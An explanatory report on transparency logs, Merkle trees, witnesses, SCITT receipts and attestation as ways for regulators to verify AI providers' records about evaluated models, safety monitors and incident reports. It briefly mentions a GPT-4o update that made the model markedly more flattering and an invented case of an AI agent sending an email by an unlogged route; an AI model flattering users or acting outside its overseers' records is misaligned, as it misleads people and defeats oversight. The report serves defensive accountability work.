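# Standards for Verifiable Logs and Remote Attestation in AI Governance

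## What AI records have to prove, and to whom

Transparency logs and remote attestation let outsiders check a company's records about its own computers. A transparency log is an append-only list of entries, published so that outsiders can detect any change or deletion. In remote attestation, a machine proves to a distant party what software and configuration it is running. Both come from computer security, and standards bodies have written specifications for both. They matter to AI governance because AI laws and audits rely heavily on records that the company under scrutiny usually writes itself.

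Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and the auditor can rule out material deception only at the highest. They call level 1 the peak of current practice and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so for now the quality of the records a company supplies often limits how reliable an audit can be.

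### Why an ordinary log file is weak evidence

A log file is a list to which software adds a line whenever something happens. Engineers keep logs to find faults, and logs used for that purpose don't need to be protected from the engineers themselves. An administrator can delete a line or change a time, and nothing in the file will show the edit. A backup might show it, but the company that keeps the log usually keeps the backups too.

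Audit records serve a different reader, described in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) as an auditor, regulator or incident responder who reconstructs events long afterwards, perhaps with only partial access to the system. This reader needs tamper-evident records, in which later changes leave a detectable trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tamper evidence in its guidance on AI agents, under the principle that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did.

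### A regulator's three questions

Suppose a provider evaluated a model in March and gave the results to a regulator. It now sells access to the model over the internet. It also promised to run a safety monitor, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones, and to send the regulator a record of every serious incident. In December the regulator asks:

- Is the provider now serving the model it evaluated?
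- Was the required safety monitor running?
- Has the regulator seen every incident record?

The product's unchanged name does little to help the regulator answer the question about the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that providers change the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the standing instructions, the filters and the serving software while keeping the same public name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The label was "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Authorities in Europe and the United States acted after reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, but it remains unclear which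 version produced the images and which version replaced it.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether a provider's own identifiers could show that a system had stayed the same. OpenAI's older interface returns a short code with each answer that, according to its documentation, identifies the configuration behind that answer. Between March and May 2026, the two researchers collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. The name with the least variation, a snapshot dated May 2024, still returned 37 different codes, and the most common covered only 18.8% of the answers. A regulator therefore could not use the codes to match December's system to March's. The variation does not show that the weights changed, because the codes may also reflect changes in hardware or serving software.

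Some services also substitute a different model outright. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that sold access to "GPT-5" while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. These findings are good evidence that customers cannot easily detect substitution, but weak evidence about what the leading developers do with their own models, because both concern companies that host or resell models made by others.

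### Hashes and signatures

Most of the standards in this field rest on two tools. The first is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same function works on a file of model weights. If the regulator had kept the hash of the weights from March, it could hash a copy of the file in December and compare the two strings.

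A hash verifies only the data it was computed from. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the hash of the weights as an identifier of the trained model, and the hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions) as an identifier of the configured product. A provider can rewrite the system prompt without changing the hash of the weights. A matching hash also does not show that the provider's servers have loaded the file. Model cards, the usual public descriptions of models, are weaker still because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, they give no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

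A hash can also commit someone to a document without revealing it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, specifies how to register signed statements in transparency logs. It allows an issuer to sign a document's hash when the document is too large or too sensitive to send. The provider in the case could register the hash of a confidential incident report today and disclose the report next year, and a matching hash would show that nobody had edited it in between.

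A digital signature ties a record to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives the example of a software-testing server that signs a short record stating that tests passed with 94.2% coverage. If somebody changes 94.2 to 95, the check fails. The reader still has to know whose key it is. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says that with Sigstore, a signing service for software, signatures become useful only alongside known identities and an agreed set of keys that readers already trust. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce signatures that pass the check.

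Together, the two tools can protect a whole log. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 40, it no longer matches the hash in entry 41. But whoever controls the storage can change an entry and then recompute everything after it, as *AuditWeave* (2026) concedes of its own design. The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the company. Transparency logs do this using Merkle trees, which are trees of hashes whose single top hash commits to every entry below it.

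### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and truth

People who call a log "trustworthy" may mean any of four things. Authenticity concerns who made the record, and integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it since. A log is complete if it includes every event that should have been logged, and true if its content is correct. Signatures give good evidence of authenticity, and hashes give good evidence of integrity if someone outside the company holds a copy of the hash. Neither gives much evidence of completeness or truth.

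*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the gap in completeness with an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it records three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, a separate server that handles all outgoing email, recorded four. The missing email can't be detected from the agent's log alone. Perhaps the agent sent it by an unlogged route, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the agent's account.

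Zhao then proves that this is a general limit. The proof assumes that the company can leave events out of its records but never invents any. If every action in one month followed the rules, and a second month differs only by one extra violation that the company left out, the records for both months are identical. Any method that reads only those records must give the same result for both, so it can never soundly confirm that every action complied. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they are valid in both months. Getting around the limit requires a record that somebody else writes. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that system flagged all 28.

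This limit applies to the question about incident records. The provider can hand over twelve properly signed incident records, and the regulator cannot tell from them whether there was a thirteenth. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in RFC 9943, where issuers can refuse to register their statements or register only some of them.

Truth is harder still to prove, because a record can be authentic, intact and complete but false. Suppose the provider's server writes "monitor running" every hour, signs the entry and sends it to the regulator at once. For November the regulator holds 720 entries, one for each hour. The signatures are the provider's and the hashes match, so the record is authentic, intact and complete. But the logging program reads the monitor's status from a settings file, and the setting stayed at "on" when the monitor crashed on 9 November. Every entry after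 the crash is false, though nobody lied. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement only proves that its issuer produced it. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that a valid signature does not show "that the attested fact is true of the world".

The regulator should therefore decide what would count as proof before it opens any log. Zhao recommends specifying the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "the monitor was running" might become "version 3 of the monitor examined every request in November". The regulator can test that claim by comparing the monitor's request count with the count from a network gateway that the monitoring team doesn't control. The possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable. Support is harder to establish than contradiction because it needs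 evidence that covers every request, while one well-documented exception can contradict the claim.

### What "attestation" means

Engineers and auditors use the word "attestation" for different acts, and Birkholz and colleagues quote a definition from each side. The engineers' definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A machine sends measurements held in its hardware (hashes of its software or configuration) with a digital signature, and the requester checks both. The auditors' definition comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary for certification and testing. It defines attestation as a formal declaration, made after a decision, that something has demonstrably met a set of requirements, which needs no hardware. Salfeld-Nebgen uses the word still more loosely, for any fact that a source has signed.

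If the provider tells the regulator that it holds "an attestation for the safety monitor", the regulator can't tell whether that means a machine's signed measurements from this morning or a consultant's letter from last spring. From here on, "attestation" alone means remote attestation, the machine procedure. A "conformity statement" is a declaration that something meets stated requirements, and a "signed statement" is a signed claim about a model, a report or another artifact.

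### How a rule can use a standard

Technical standards gain force when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. They do not bind anyone by themselves, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) describes its own standards as voluntary.

The most direct way for a rule to use a standard is to name it and make it mandatory. US federal rules do this through incorporation by reference. *ISO IBR Standards*, a list from the American National Standards Institute, includes the 2005 and 2017 editions of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories. Naming a standard lets everyone know exactly what to do, but a rule that names a dated edition still requires that edition until somebody amends the rule.

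A softer method, presumption, works in the EU through harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it satisfies the matching legal duty. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its approach is good enough.

Standards can also take effect through purchasing conditions and audit criteria, which need no new legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include frontier AI audits in their procurement requirements, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence.

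Finally, a rule can require a property and leave the method open. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites one such rule, a control in the NIST security catalogue SP 800-53 on protecting audit information against unauthorised change and deletion. Such wording stays usable as methods change, but weak methods may satisfy it. If a rule requires only "tamper-evident logs", a provider could offer a hash chain on its own servers, which it can recompute at any time. A better rule would also state whom the logs must be protected against.

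### What kind of document a standard is

Before citing a specification, a regulator should check what sort of document it is, because many look alike. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, publishes its finished documents as RFCs (Requests for Comments). Some RFCs are standards, but others are labelled Informational, Experimental or Historic. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) states that those are not Internet Standards "in any sense".

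RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF standards track. Despite the tentative name, *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, Bradner and Turner, 2014) describes documents at this level as stable and well reviewed, and notes that most popular IETF protocols never move beyond it. The next level, Internet Standard, requires significant implementation and successful use. A Proposed Standard usually requires neither, so RFC 9943's status is not evidence that anyone has run it at scale.

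An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. It expires after six months unless someone updates it, and Salz and Bradner write that such drafts "have no formal status". Their text is itself an Internet-Draft that proposes revising the IETF's rules; the rules in force are the eight RFCs listed in the RFC Editor's *BCP 9*. Drafts can look official. For example, AIMS, a draft on identity for AI agents, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission in April 2026. An IETF working group had adopted it by September, but it remained a draft, and Zhao notes that a MUST in a draft creates no legal duty.

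ISO has its own hierarchy of documents. According to ISO, its main product is the International Standard. It publishes a Technical Specification when work is still in development or members cannot yet agree, and a Publicly Available Specification, which lasts six years at most, when the need is urgent. Technical Reports contain only information, so a rule demanding compliance with one would give companies no requirements to meet.

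Communities outside these bodies also write specifications. The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP) maintains several that transparency logs use. According to C2SP's *The Community Cryptography Specification Project*, each document's maintainers decide what goes in, decisions are "not based on consensus", and the results are "specifications, not standards". Other communities work more formally. *Standards Lab Where Open Source Meets Due Process* describes a template with governance rules and a documented record of consensus. C2SP's specifications are free to read and reuse. Each release has a version number, and maintainers can publish a new version at any time, so a regulator who cites a specification should name the exact version.

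## Transparency logs and Certificate Transparency

An outsider checking one entry of a hash chain against the latest hash needs every later entry, which soon becomes impractical as the chain grows. With a Merkle tree, the outsider needs only about 30 hashes, even for a log with a billion entries. Much of the practical experience with Merkle tree logs comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system for recording the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers.

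### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Suppose the provider in the regulator's case keeps its incident reports in a log, and the log holds eight. Two formulas turn them into a tree. They come from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which the IETF published as RFC 9162. With SHA-256 as the hash function, they are:

```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
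```

The bars mean "joined end to end", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Applying the first formula to the eight reports gives eight leaf hashes, labelled a to h below. The second formula combines neighbouring hashes, so a and b give ab, c and d give cd, and so on upwards until only one hash is left.

```
                   top hash
                /            \
           abcd                efgh
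          /    \              /    \
        ab      cd          ef      gh
       /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d      e    f  g    h
      1    2  3    4      5    6  7    8
```

If someone changes one letter of report 6, the hashes f, ef and efgh and the top hash all change. The operator therefore only has to publish a signed checkpoint with the log's name, size and top hash. Anyone who keeps that checkpoint can detect a later change to any of the eight reports.

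The two prefixes stop an operator from passing off a node as an entry. Without them, an entry made by joining e and f would have the same hash as the node ef, so two different lists of entries could share a top hash.

### Inclusion proofs and consistency proofs

Say the regulator holds a copy of report 6 and the checkpoint, and wants to know whether the report is in the log. The operator sends the report's position and three hashes: e, gh and abcd. The regulator then does four calculations:

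1. Hash report 6 to get f.
2. Join e and f, and hash them to get ef.
3. Join ef and gh, and hash them to get efgh.
4. Join abcd and efgh, and hash them to get the top hash.

If the result equals the top hash in the checkpoint, report 6 is in the log, and the regulator has confirmed this without seeing the other seven reports. To fake this proof for a report that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

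A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries have not changed. Suppose the regulator also saved a checkpoint when the log held only six reports. Six entries don't fill a balanced tree, so RFC 9162 puts the first four, the largest possible power of two, on the left. The old top hash is therefore SHA-256(0x01 || abcd || ef). The operator again sends three hashes: ef, gh and abcd. The regulator computes the old top hash from abcd and ef, and the new one from all three. If both match the saved checkpoints, the first six reports are unchanged. If the operator had rewritten report 3 between the two checkpoints, abcd would have changed, and no single value of abcd could produce both top hashes.

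Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. The proof for a log with n entries needs about log2(n) hashes, which is three for eight entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes long, while sending the regulator all the leaf hashes would take 32 gigabytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof.

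These proofs don't show that a report is true, or even that it is the latest one on its subject. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who has designed several current log systems, points out the second limit in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. A provider could prove that a good evaluation from March is in the log without mentioning a bad one from October, which others would find only by reading the log.

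### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the bank's domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain, signs the certificate. Browsers generally accept any trusted CA's signature for any domain, so one careless or hacked CA can put every website at risk. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* explains that before Certificate Transparency (CT), a CA could issue a malicious certificate, attackers could use it against a few people, and nobody else might ever notice. A team led by Google introduced CT in 2013 to make such certificates visible.

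The process has five steps:

1. The CA sends the logs a precertificate, which announces the certificate it is about to issue.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate leads back to a CA it accepts. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a signed promise to add the entry to its tree.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and the website presents them to every visitor.
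4. The visitor's browser checks the SCTs and refuses the connection if there are too few.
5. Monitors download new entries from the logs and look for certificates that shouldn't exist.

After issuing an SCT, a log must add the certificate within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. The browser's check that the SCT is genuine does not show whether the log later added the certificate. If the log never did, the SCT becomes evidence against it, because anyone who holds the SCT can request an inclusion proof that the log cannot provide. Valsorda notes that newer transparency logs give the user's software an inclusion proof immediately instead of a promise to add the entry later.

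Certificate Transparency (CT) makes certificates public, so a bank that finds one it didn't order can get the certificate authority to revoke it. CT doesn't prevent the bad certificate from being issued. This part of the design is hard to copy for AI. A bank can easily recognise a false entry about itself and has a strong reason to look for one. An auditor could likewise spot a forged report in its own name, but few outsiders could recognise a false entry about a safety monitor or a model's test results. Anyone monitoring a public log of AI records would therefore need another source of information, such as a regulator's own copy of an earlier hash.

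### Two Experimental RFCs and the move to static logs

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), published as RFC 6962, is the original specification. RFC 9162 made it obsolete and added detailed algorithms for checking proofs, among other changes. Both RFCs are Experimental, so neither is on the IETF's standards track.

Log operators largely ignored RFC 9162, which replaced RFC 6962. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* accepts logs that follow RFC 6962 or the Static CT API, a newer C2SP specification, but not RFC 9162. Apple also refers to RFC 6962 in its log programme's rules. A law that required "the current IETF specification for Certificate Transparency" would refer to RFC 9162, which Chrome's programme doesn't use. RFC 9162 is still useful as a definition of the tree and its proofs. Laurie and colleagues remark that the mechanism could log any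 kind of data, though most of the document deals with certificates.

Operators moved to the Static CT API because the original design became too expensive to run as the web grew. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit CA that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Let's Encrypt kept its logs in relational databases and split them into six-month pieces of 7 to 10 terabytes each. One test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-tebibyte limit. Monitors trying to read whole logs overloaded the databases, and limits on their requests slowed their search for bad certificates. Aas adds that several important logs also missed their maximum merge delay, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does this.

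The Static CT API, which Valsorda designed, stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 hashes or certificates and never changes once it is full, so any web server or cache can deliver it and the log doesn't have to compute a response for each reader. In Let's Encrypt's version, the log also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the SCT, so the SCT is no longer a promise to add the certificate later. Chrome allows static logs up to one minute to add a certificate after issuing its SCT.

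Let's Encrypt's RFC 6962 logs became read-only on 30 November 2025 and closed on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists static logs. Aas put the cloud costs of the old logs at "approaching seven figures" a year. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda reports that the software company Geomys runs a static log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In June 2026 that log took up 314 gibibytes on a single server. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Let's Encrypt's covers several logs on a commercial cloud and Geomys has its own machine. McPherrin thought Let's Encrypt's static logs might cost more than the Geomys log, but still far less than the old ones.

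MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the cost argument. MerkleMap, which runs a certificate monitoring service, calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price, and thinks the whole database setup should cost at most $200,000. It stores over 18 billion certificates in its own database for much less than Let's Encrypt's figure. Neither side has published an itemised bill, so it is hard to say who is right about the old logs. The savings from static files are easier to believe because Geomys has published hardware and traffic figures for a log in daily use.

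MerkleMap also objects that Chrome's market power, not an IETF process, brought the new design into use. This is a fair description, and it matters to anyone who wants to cite the specification in a rule, because C2SP doesn't decide by consensus.

Chrome introduced the design gradually. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept SCTs from static logs as long as each certificate also had one from an RFC 6962 log, so certificates would still work if the new software failed. Nine months later, in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) reported that three operators had static logs in Chrome's programme, running two different software implementations, and proposed dropping the RFC 6962 requirement. Chrome's policy no longer includes that requirement.

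The cost of running a log for AI records is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. A provider's model releases, audit reports and incident reports might total thousands of entries a year, while a large CT log can take in almost two billion in six months. Valsorda added a complete transparency log to a small web service with fewer than 500 lines of code.

### Why inclusion proofs don't stop a split view

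In a split view, a log operator shows different histories to different readers. Suppose the provider runs a public log of the model versions that passed its safety evaluation, and customers' software accepts a version only if it comes with an inclusion proof. The provider wants to sell a cheaper version that it never evaluated, so it copies the log and adds an entry for that version to the copy. It then gives customers checkpoints and proofs from the copy, while the regulator monitoring the log sees the original.

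Every signature is valid, and every inclusion proof passes. An inclusion proof ties an entry to a top hash, but the provider chooses which top hash each reader gets. Consistency proofs don't help as long as the provider always shows a given reader the same copy of the log. The regulator can read its whole copy every day and never find the cheap version.

A customer and the regulator can catch a provider that shows them conflicting versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints signed by the provider with the same size but different top hashes prove misconduct. If the sizes differ, the provider cannot produce a consistency proof between them. But customers have no routine way to compare checkpoints with a regulator.

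Laurie and colleagues concede in RFC 9162 that a log can evade its checks in this way, so readers have to treat each log as "a trusted third party", and they leave the remedy to other documents. Valsorda calls logs without a defence against split views "just a complicated signature algorithm". CT reduces the risk by requiring SCTs from two different operators, so hiding a certificate takes misconduct by both. That protection disappears if the company under scrutiny runs the only log.

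### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks a log's consistency and countersigns its checkpoints. Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the log's signature, confirms that the old size matches its own record, and verifies the proof. If all three checks pass, it saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature. From then on, it refuses to sign any checkpoint that conflicts with the saved one.

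A witness has to store only one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries, so it takes few resources to run. Because it doesn't read the entries, the same witness can serve logs of certificates, software or AI incident reports, but it can't detect a false entry. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where the witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate and somebody else has to check.

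A single witness may be offline, hacked or colluding with the operator, so readers usually require signatures from k out of n witnesses. Valsorda's example, a server that publishes people's encryption keys, requires two of three witnesses, run by Google, the privacy company Mullvad and Geomys. Two conflicting histories would need four signatures in total, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do.

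Who runs the witnesses matters as much as how many there are. In this example, Geomys runs both the log and one of the witnesses. Its witness could sign two conflicting histories, while Google's signed one and Mullvad's signed the other. Each history would then have two signatures, even though Google and Mullvad had followed the protocol. A regulator should therefore count only witnesses that the AI provider doesn't control.

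A low threshold can fail even if every witness is honest. With a threshold of 3 out of 10, three witnesses could sign one history and three others a second one, and none of them would see a conflict. Valsorda proposes giving monitors signatures from at least 8 of the 10. Since 3 + 8 is more than 10, at least one witness must appear in both groups. In general, if users require signatures from k of n witnesses and monitors require m, the groups overlap by at least k + m − n witnesses. If both require 7 out of 10, the overlap is at least four, so even three dishonest witnesses could not hide a split view. Three witnesses could also be offline without stopping the log.

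C2SP's witness protocol does not yet specify how monitors should obtain the larger set of signatures, and that part of the document is still marked "TBD". The protocol also has to prevent an operator from showing monitors an old checkpoint that lacks the latest entries. The timestamp in each witness signature helps, because a monitor can reject a checkpoint whose newest signature is, say, more than a day old.

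C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends that new witnesses use ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break many of today's signatures.

The public network of witnesses isn't ready to support a legal duty. Google offers witnesses for development and staging (testing under realistic conditions) but is still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that IPng, a small network operator, has load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. IPng promises best-effort support for that witness until late 2029, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that they have "decent odds of encountering bugs".

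An older effort, ArmoredWitness, placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world. Transparency.dev acknowledges that one Google team is responsible for all of them, so a reader who doesn't trust that team gains little from having 15 devices instead of one.

Rather than wait for the network to mature, a regulator could run a witness itself and ask an auditor, a university and a foreign regulator to do the same. The software is free, and the workload for a few dozen AI logs would be tiny. Keeping the witnesses online and their keys safe for years would be harder, and the volunteers who run today's public witnesses don't promise to do that.

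### Why certificate authorities comply

CAs log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for one that lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, if a site provides no SCTs, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning.

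Until 2026, a CA could deliberately leave a certificate out of the logs. Some customers asked for this to keep a domain name private, for example before a product launch, and accepted that browsers would show warnings. According to DigiCert, a large CA, the Chrome Root Program required all CAs that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate and final certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026. DigiCert removed its opt-outs on 1 June and began logging even its test certificates.

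Under the new rule, a CA that fails to log a public certificate issued after the deadline breaks the conditions on which Google Chrome trusts it. Previously, Chrome rejected unlogged certificates but did not regard issuing them as a violation. Detecting an omission still depends on someone coming across the certificate in use.

Chrome also sets rules for the logs, which *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) summarizes as 99% availability and 100% correctness. A log is correct if its contents are consistent, its proofs are valid and it never exceeds its maximum merge delay. Chrome measures availability over three months, which by Valsorda's calculation allows nearly 22 hours of downtime. Chrome originally measured only requests for the latest checkpoint, so a log could count as available while monitors were unable to download its entries. *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements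 for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) extended the measurement to other functions.

A short outage does little harm because CAs can use another log, but an error in the tree is much more serious. In September 2025, a bug in Google's log software, TesseraCT, put incorrect data into entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365 of halloumi2026h2, one of IPng's new logs. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (Van Pelt, 2025) records that IPng retired the log on 8 September and replaced it with a new one. Browsers had not yet added IPng's logs to their lists, so no website was affected.

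Two bad entries among more than four million were enough to break the log because entries in an append-only log cannot be repaired. Correcting one would change the top hash, and the operator could no longer prove consistency with its earlier checkpoints. A regulator that requires transparency logs for AI incidents should expect such faults and decide beforehand how a provider may replace a broken log. Otherwise a provider could use a bug as an excuse to start again with a clean history. Ordinary mistakes in a report are easier to handle because the provider can add a correction as a new entry and leave the original in place.

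Operators don't need a formal audit to run a CT log. McPherrin explains that outsiders can check a log's availability and correctness just by watching it. The browser companies make the final decision about which logs to accept, and Google Chrome reserves the right to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". This gives a few companies a great deal of power. Wilson, in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, tells operators who want Firefox to accept their logs to apply through the programme run by Google, which also runs its own logs.

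### Who could play the browser's role for AI?

A browser is well placed to enforce CT because it sits between the website and the visitor, checks every connection automatically, and can refuse one without a court order. It can also be strict, because a website whose CA misbehaves can buy a certificate from another CA the same day.

In AI, often no independent party has that role. A provider typically runs the model on servers it controls and offers it through its own app, so it would be checking its own compliance. A regulator is independent and can impose penalties, but it acts after months of investigation and doesn't see individual requests. Cloud platforms that sell other companies' models could refuse to list a model whose records are not in an accepted log, but they earn money from those sales, and a provider could still sell directly to customers.

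Large buyers, especially governments, look like the best candidates to enforce logging for now. Brundage and colleagues already want governments to include AI audits in their procurement requirements. A government department could go further and send its AI traffic through a gateway that works much like Chrome, blocking any model version that lacks an inclusion proof or signatures from enough independent witnesses. Providers that wanted the contract would have to log their releases, and other customers could read the same log.

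Such a gateway could confirm that the provider logged version 12, but not that version 12 produced the answer, because the provider's server could report the wrong version. A browser avoids this problem because the website must prove during each connection that it holds the private key matching its certificate. An AI provider would need remote attestation, or something like it, to offer similar proof.

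The other weakness is that when only one or two models can do a department's work, blocking them hurts the department as much as the provider, so officials will be tempted to make exceptions. Chrome plans for failures by accepting SCTs from any of several logs, and it stops enforcing CT in a browser that has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs. An AI buyer would need similar fallback rules, written before the first outage so that nobody has to invent an exception under pressure.

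## Registering signed statements about models and audits

Certificate Transparency (CT) logs accept only certificates, but a Merkle tree works the same way whatever its entries contain. An IETF working group has built a general version called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which can log any signed claim about a product. An evaluator could use it to register a model's test results, and an audit firm could register its report.

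Two RFCs define SCITT, and the IETF published both as Proposed Standards in June 2026. RFC 9943, by Birkholz and colleagues, sets out the roles and the rules for registration. RFC 9942, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipts. CBOR is a compact binary data format, and COSE is a standard way to sign data in that format.

### From certificates to any signed claim

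The parts of CT and SCITT correspond roughly as follows:

| Certificate Transparency | SCITT | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Issuer | The evaluator |
| Certificate | Signed statement | The evaluator's signed results |
| CT log | Transparency service | The organisation that runs the log |
| Signed certificate timestamp (SCT) | Receipt | The log's signed proof of registration |
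| Certificate with its SCTs | Transparent statement | The results with the receipt attached |
| Browser | Relying party | The regulator |

A SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt, whereas older CT logs issue SCTs, which are only promises to register an entry later.

SCITT also doesn't restrict what a statement contains. The service can register a statement without inspecting its contents, which the issuer may encrypt. Two evaluators can register opposite verdicts on the same model, and each reader decides which to trust. An issuer can also register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts, which helps if a regulator doesn't want to depend on one operator.

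### Registration policies

A registration policy is the set of conditions that a statement must meet before a service will log it. RFC 9943 makes a few checks mandatory:

- The statement names its issuer and its subject in the header that the signature covers.
- The signature is valid.
- The issuer's key leads back to a trust anchor, such as a root certificate or an identity provider that the service has listed as trusted.

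Everything beyond that is up to the operator. One service might accept any statement with a valid signature from a known key. Another might accept statements only from accredited evaluators and reject reports that omit the test version. Both would comply with RFC 9943, but the second service's receipts would be much more useful to a regulator. A rule that requires "a SCITT receipt" should therefore also specify what the registration policy must contain.

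The RFC makes policies easy to audit. A service must register its policy and trust anchors in its own log, apply the latest registered version, and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. An operator may change the policy at any time, but if it loosened the rules for one afternoon to admit an unaccredited evaluator, the log would contain both that change and its reversal. The RFC doesn't define a format for policies, so auditors will have to learn each operator's format.

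Registration has five steps:

1. The client, which is the software that submits the statement, authenticates itself to the service.
2. The service verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required headers are present. It may also inspect the payload.
3. The service applies its registration policy.
4. The service adds the statement to the log, after removing any header data that the signature doesn't cover.
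5. The service returns a receipt, either immediately or later.

The client need not belong to the issuer. An AI provider could submit a statement that its evaluator signed, for example.

### An evaluator's statement and its receipt

Suppose an outside evaluator tested the provider's model in March. It hashes the weights and its report, and signs a statement that contains both hashes. The report itself stays private. On the wire the statement is binary, with numbers for field names, but in readable form it might look like this:

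```
SIGNED STATEMENT
  Header (covered by the signature)
    Algorithm       ES256
    Key             evaluator-key-3
    Issuer          evaluator.example
    Subject         provider.example/model-12
    Issued at       14 March 2026
    Content type    application/json
  Payload
    Weights         SHA-256 4be1...
    Report          SHA-256 a07c...
    Result          passed, test version 3
  Signature         made with the evaluator's key
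```

The evaluator sends this to a transparency service at log.example. To keep the numbers small, say it becomes entry 6 in a log of eight entries, like the tree drawn earlier. The service returns this receipt:

```
RECEIPT
  Header (covered by the signature)
    Algorithm       ES256
    Key             log-key-1
    Log structure   RFC9162_SHA256
    Issuer          log.example
    Subject         provider.example/model-12
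  Proof
    Log size        8
    Position        5 (counting from 0)
    Hashes          e, gh, abcd
  Payload           none
  Signature         made with the log's key
```

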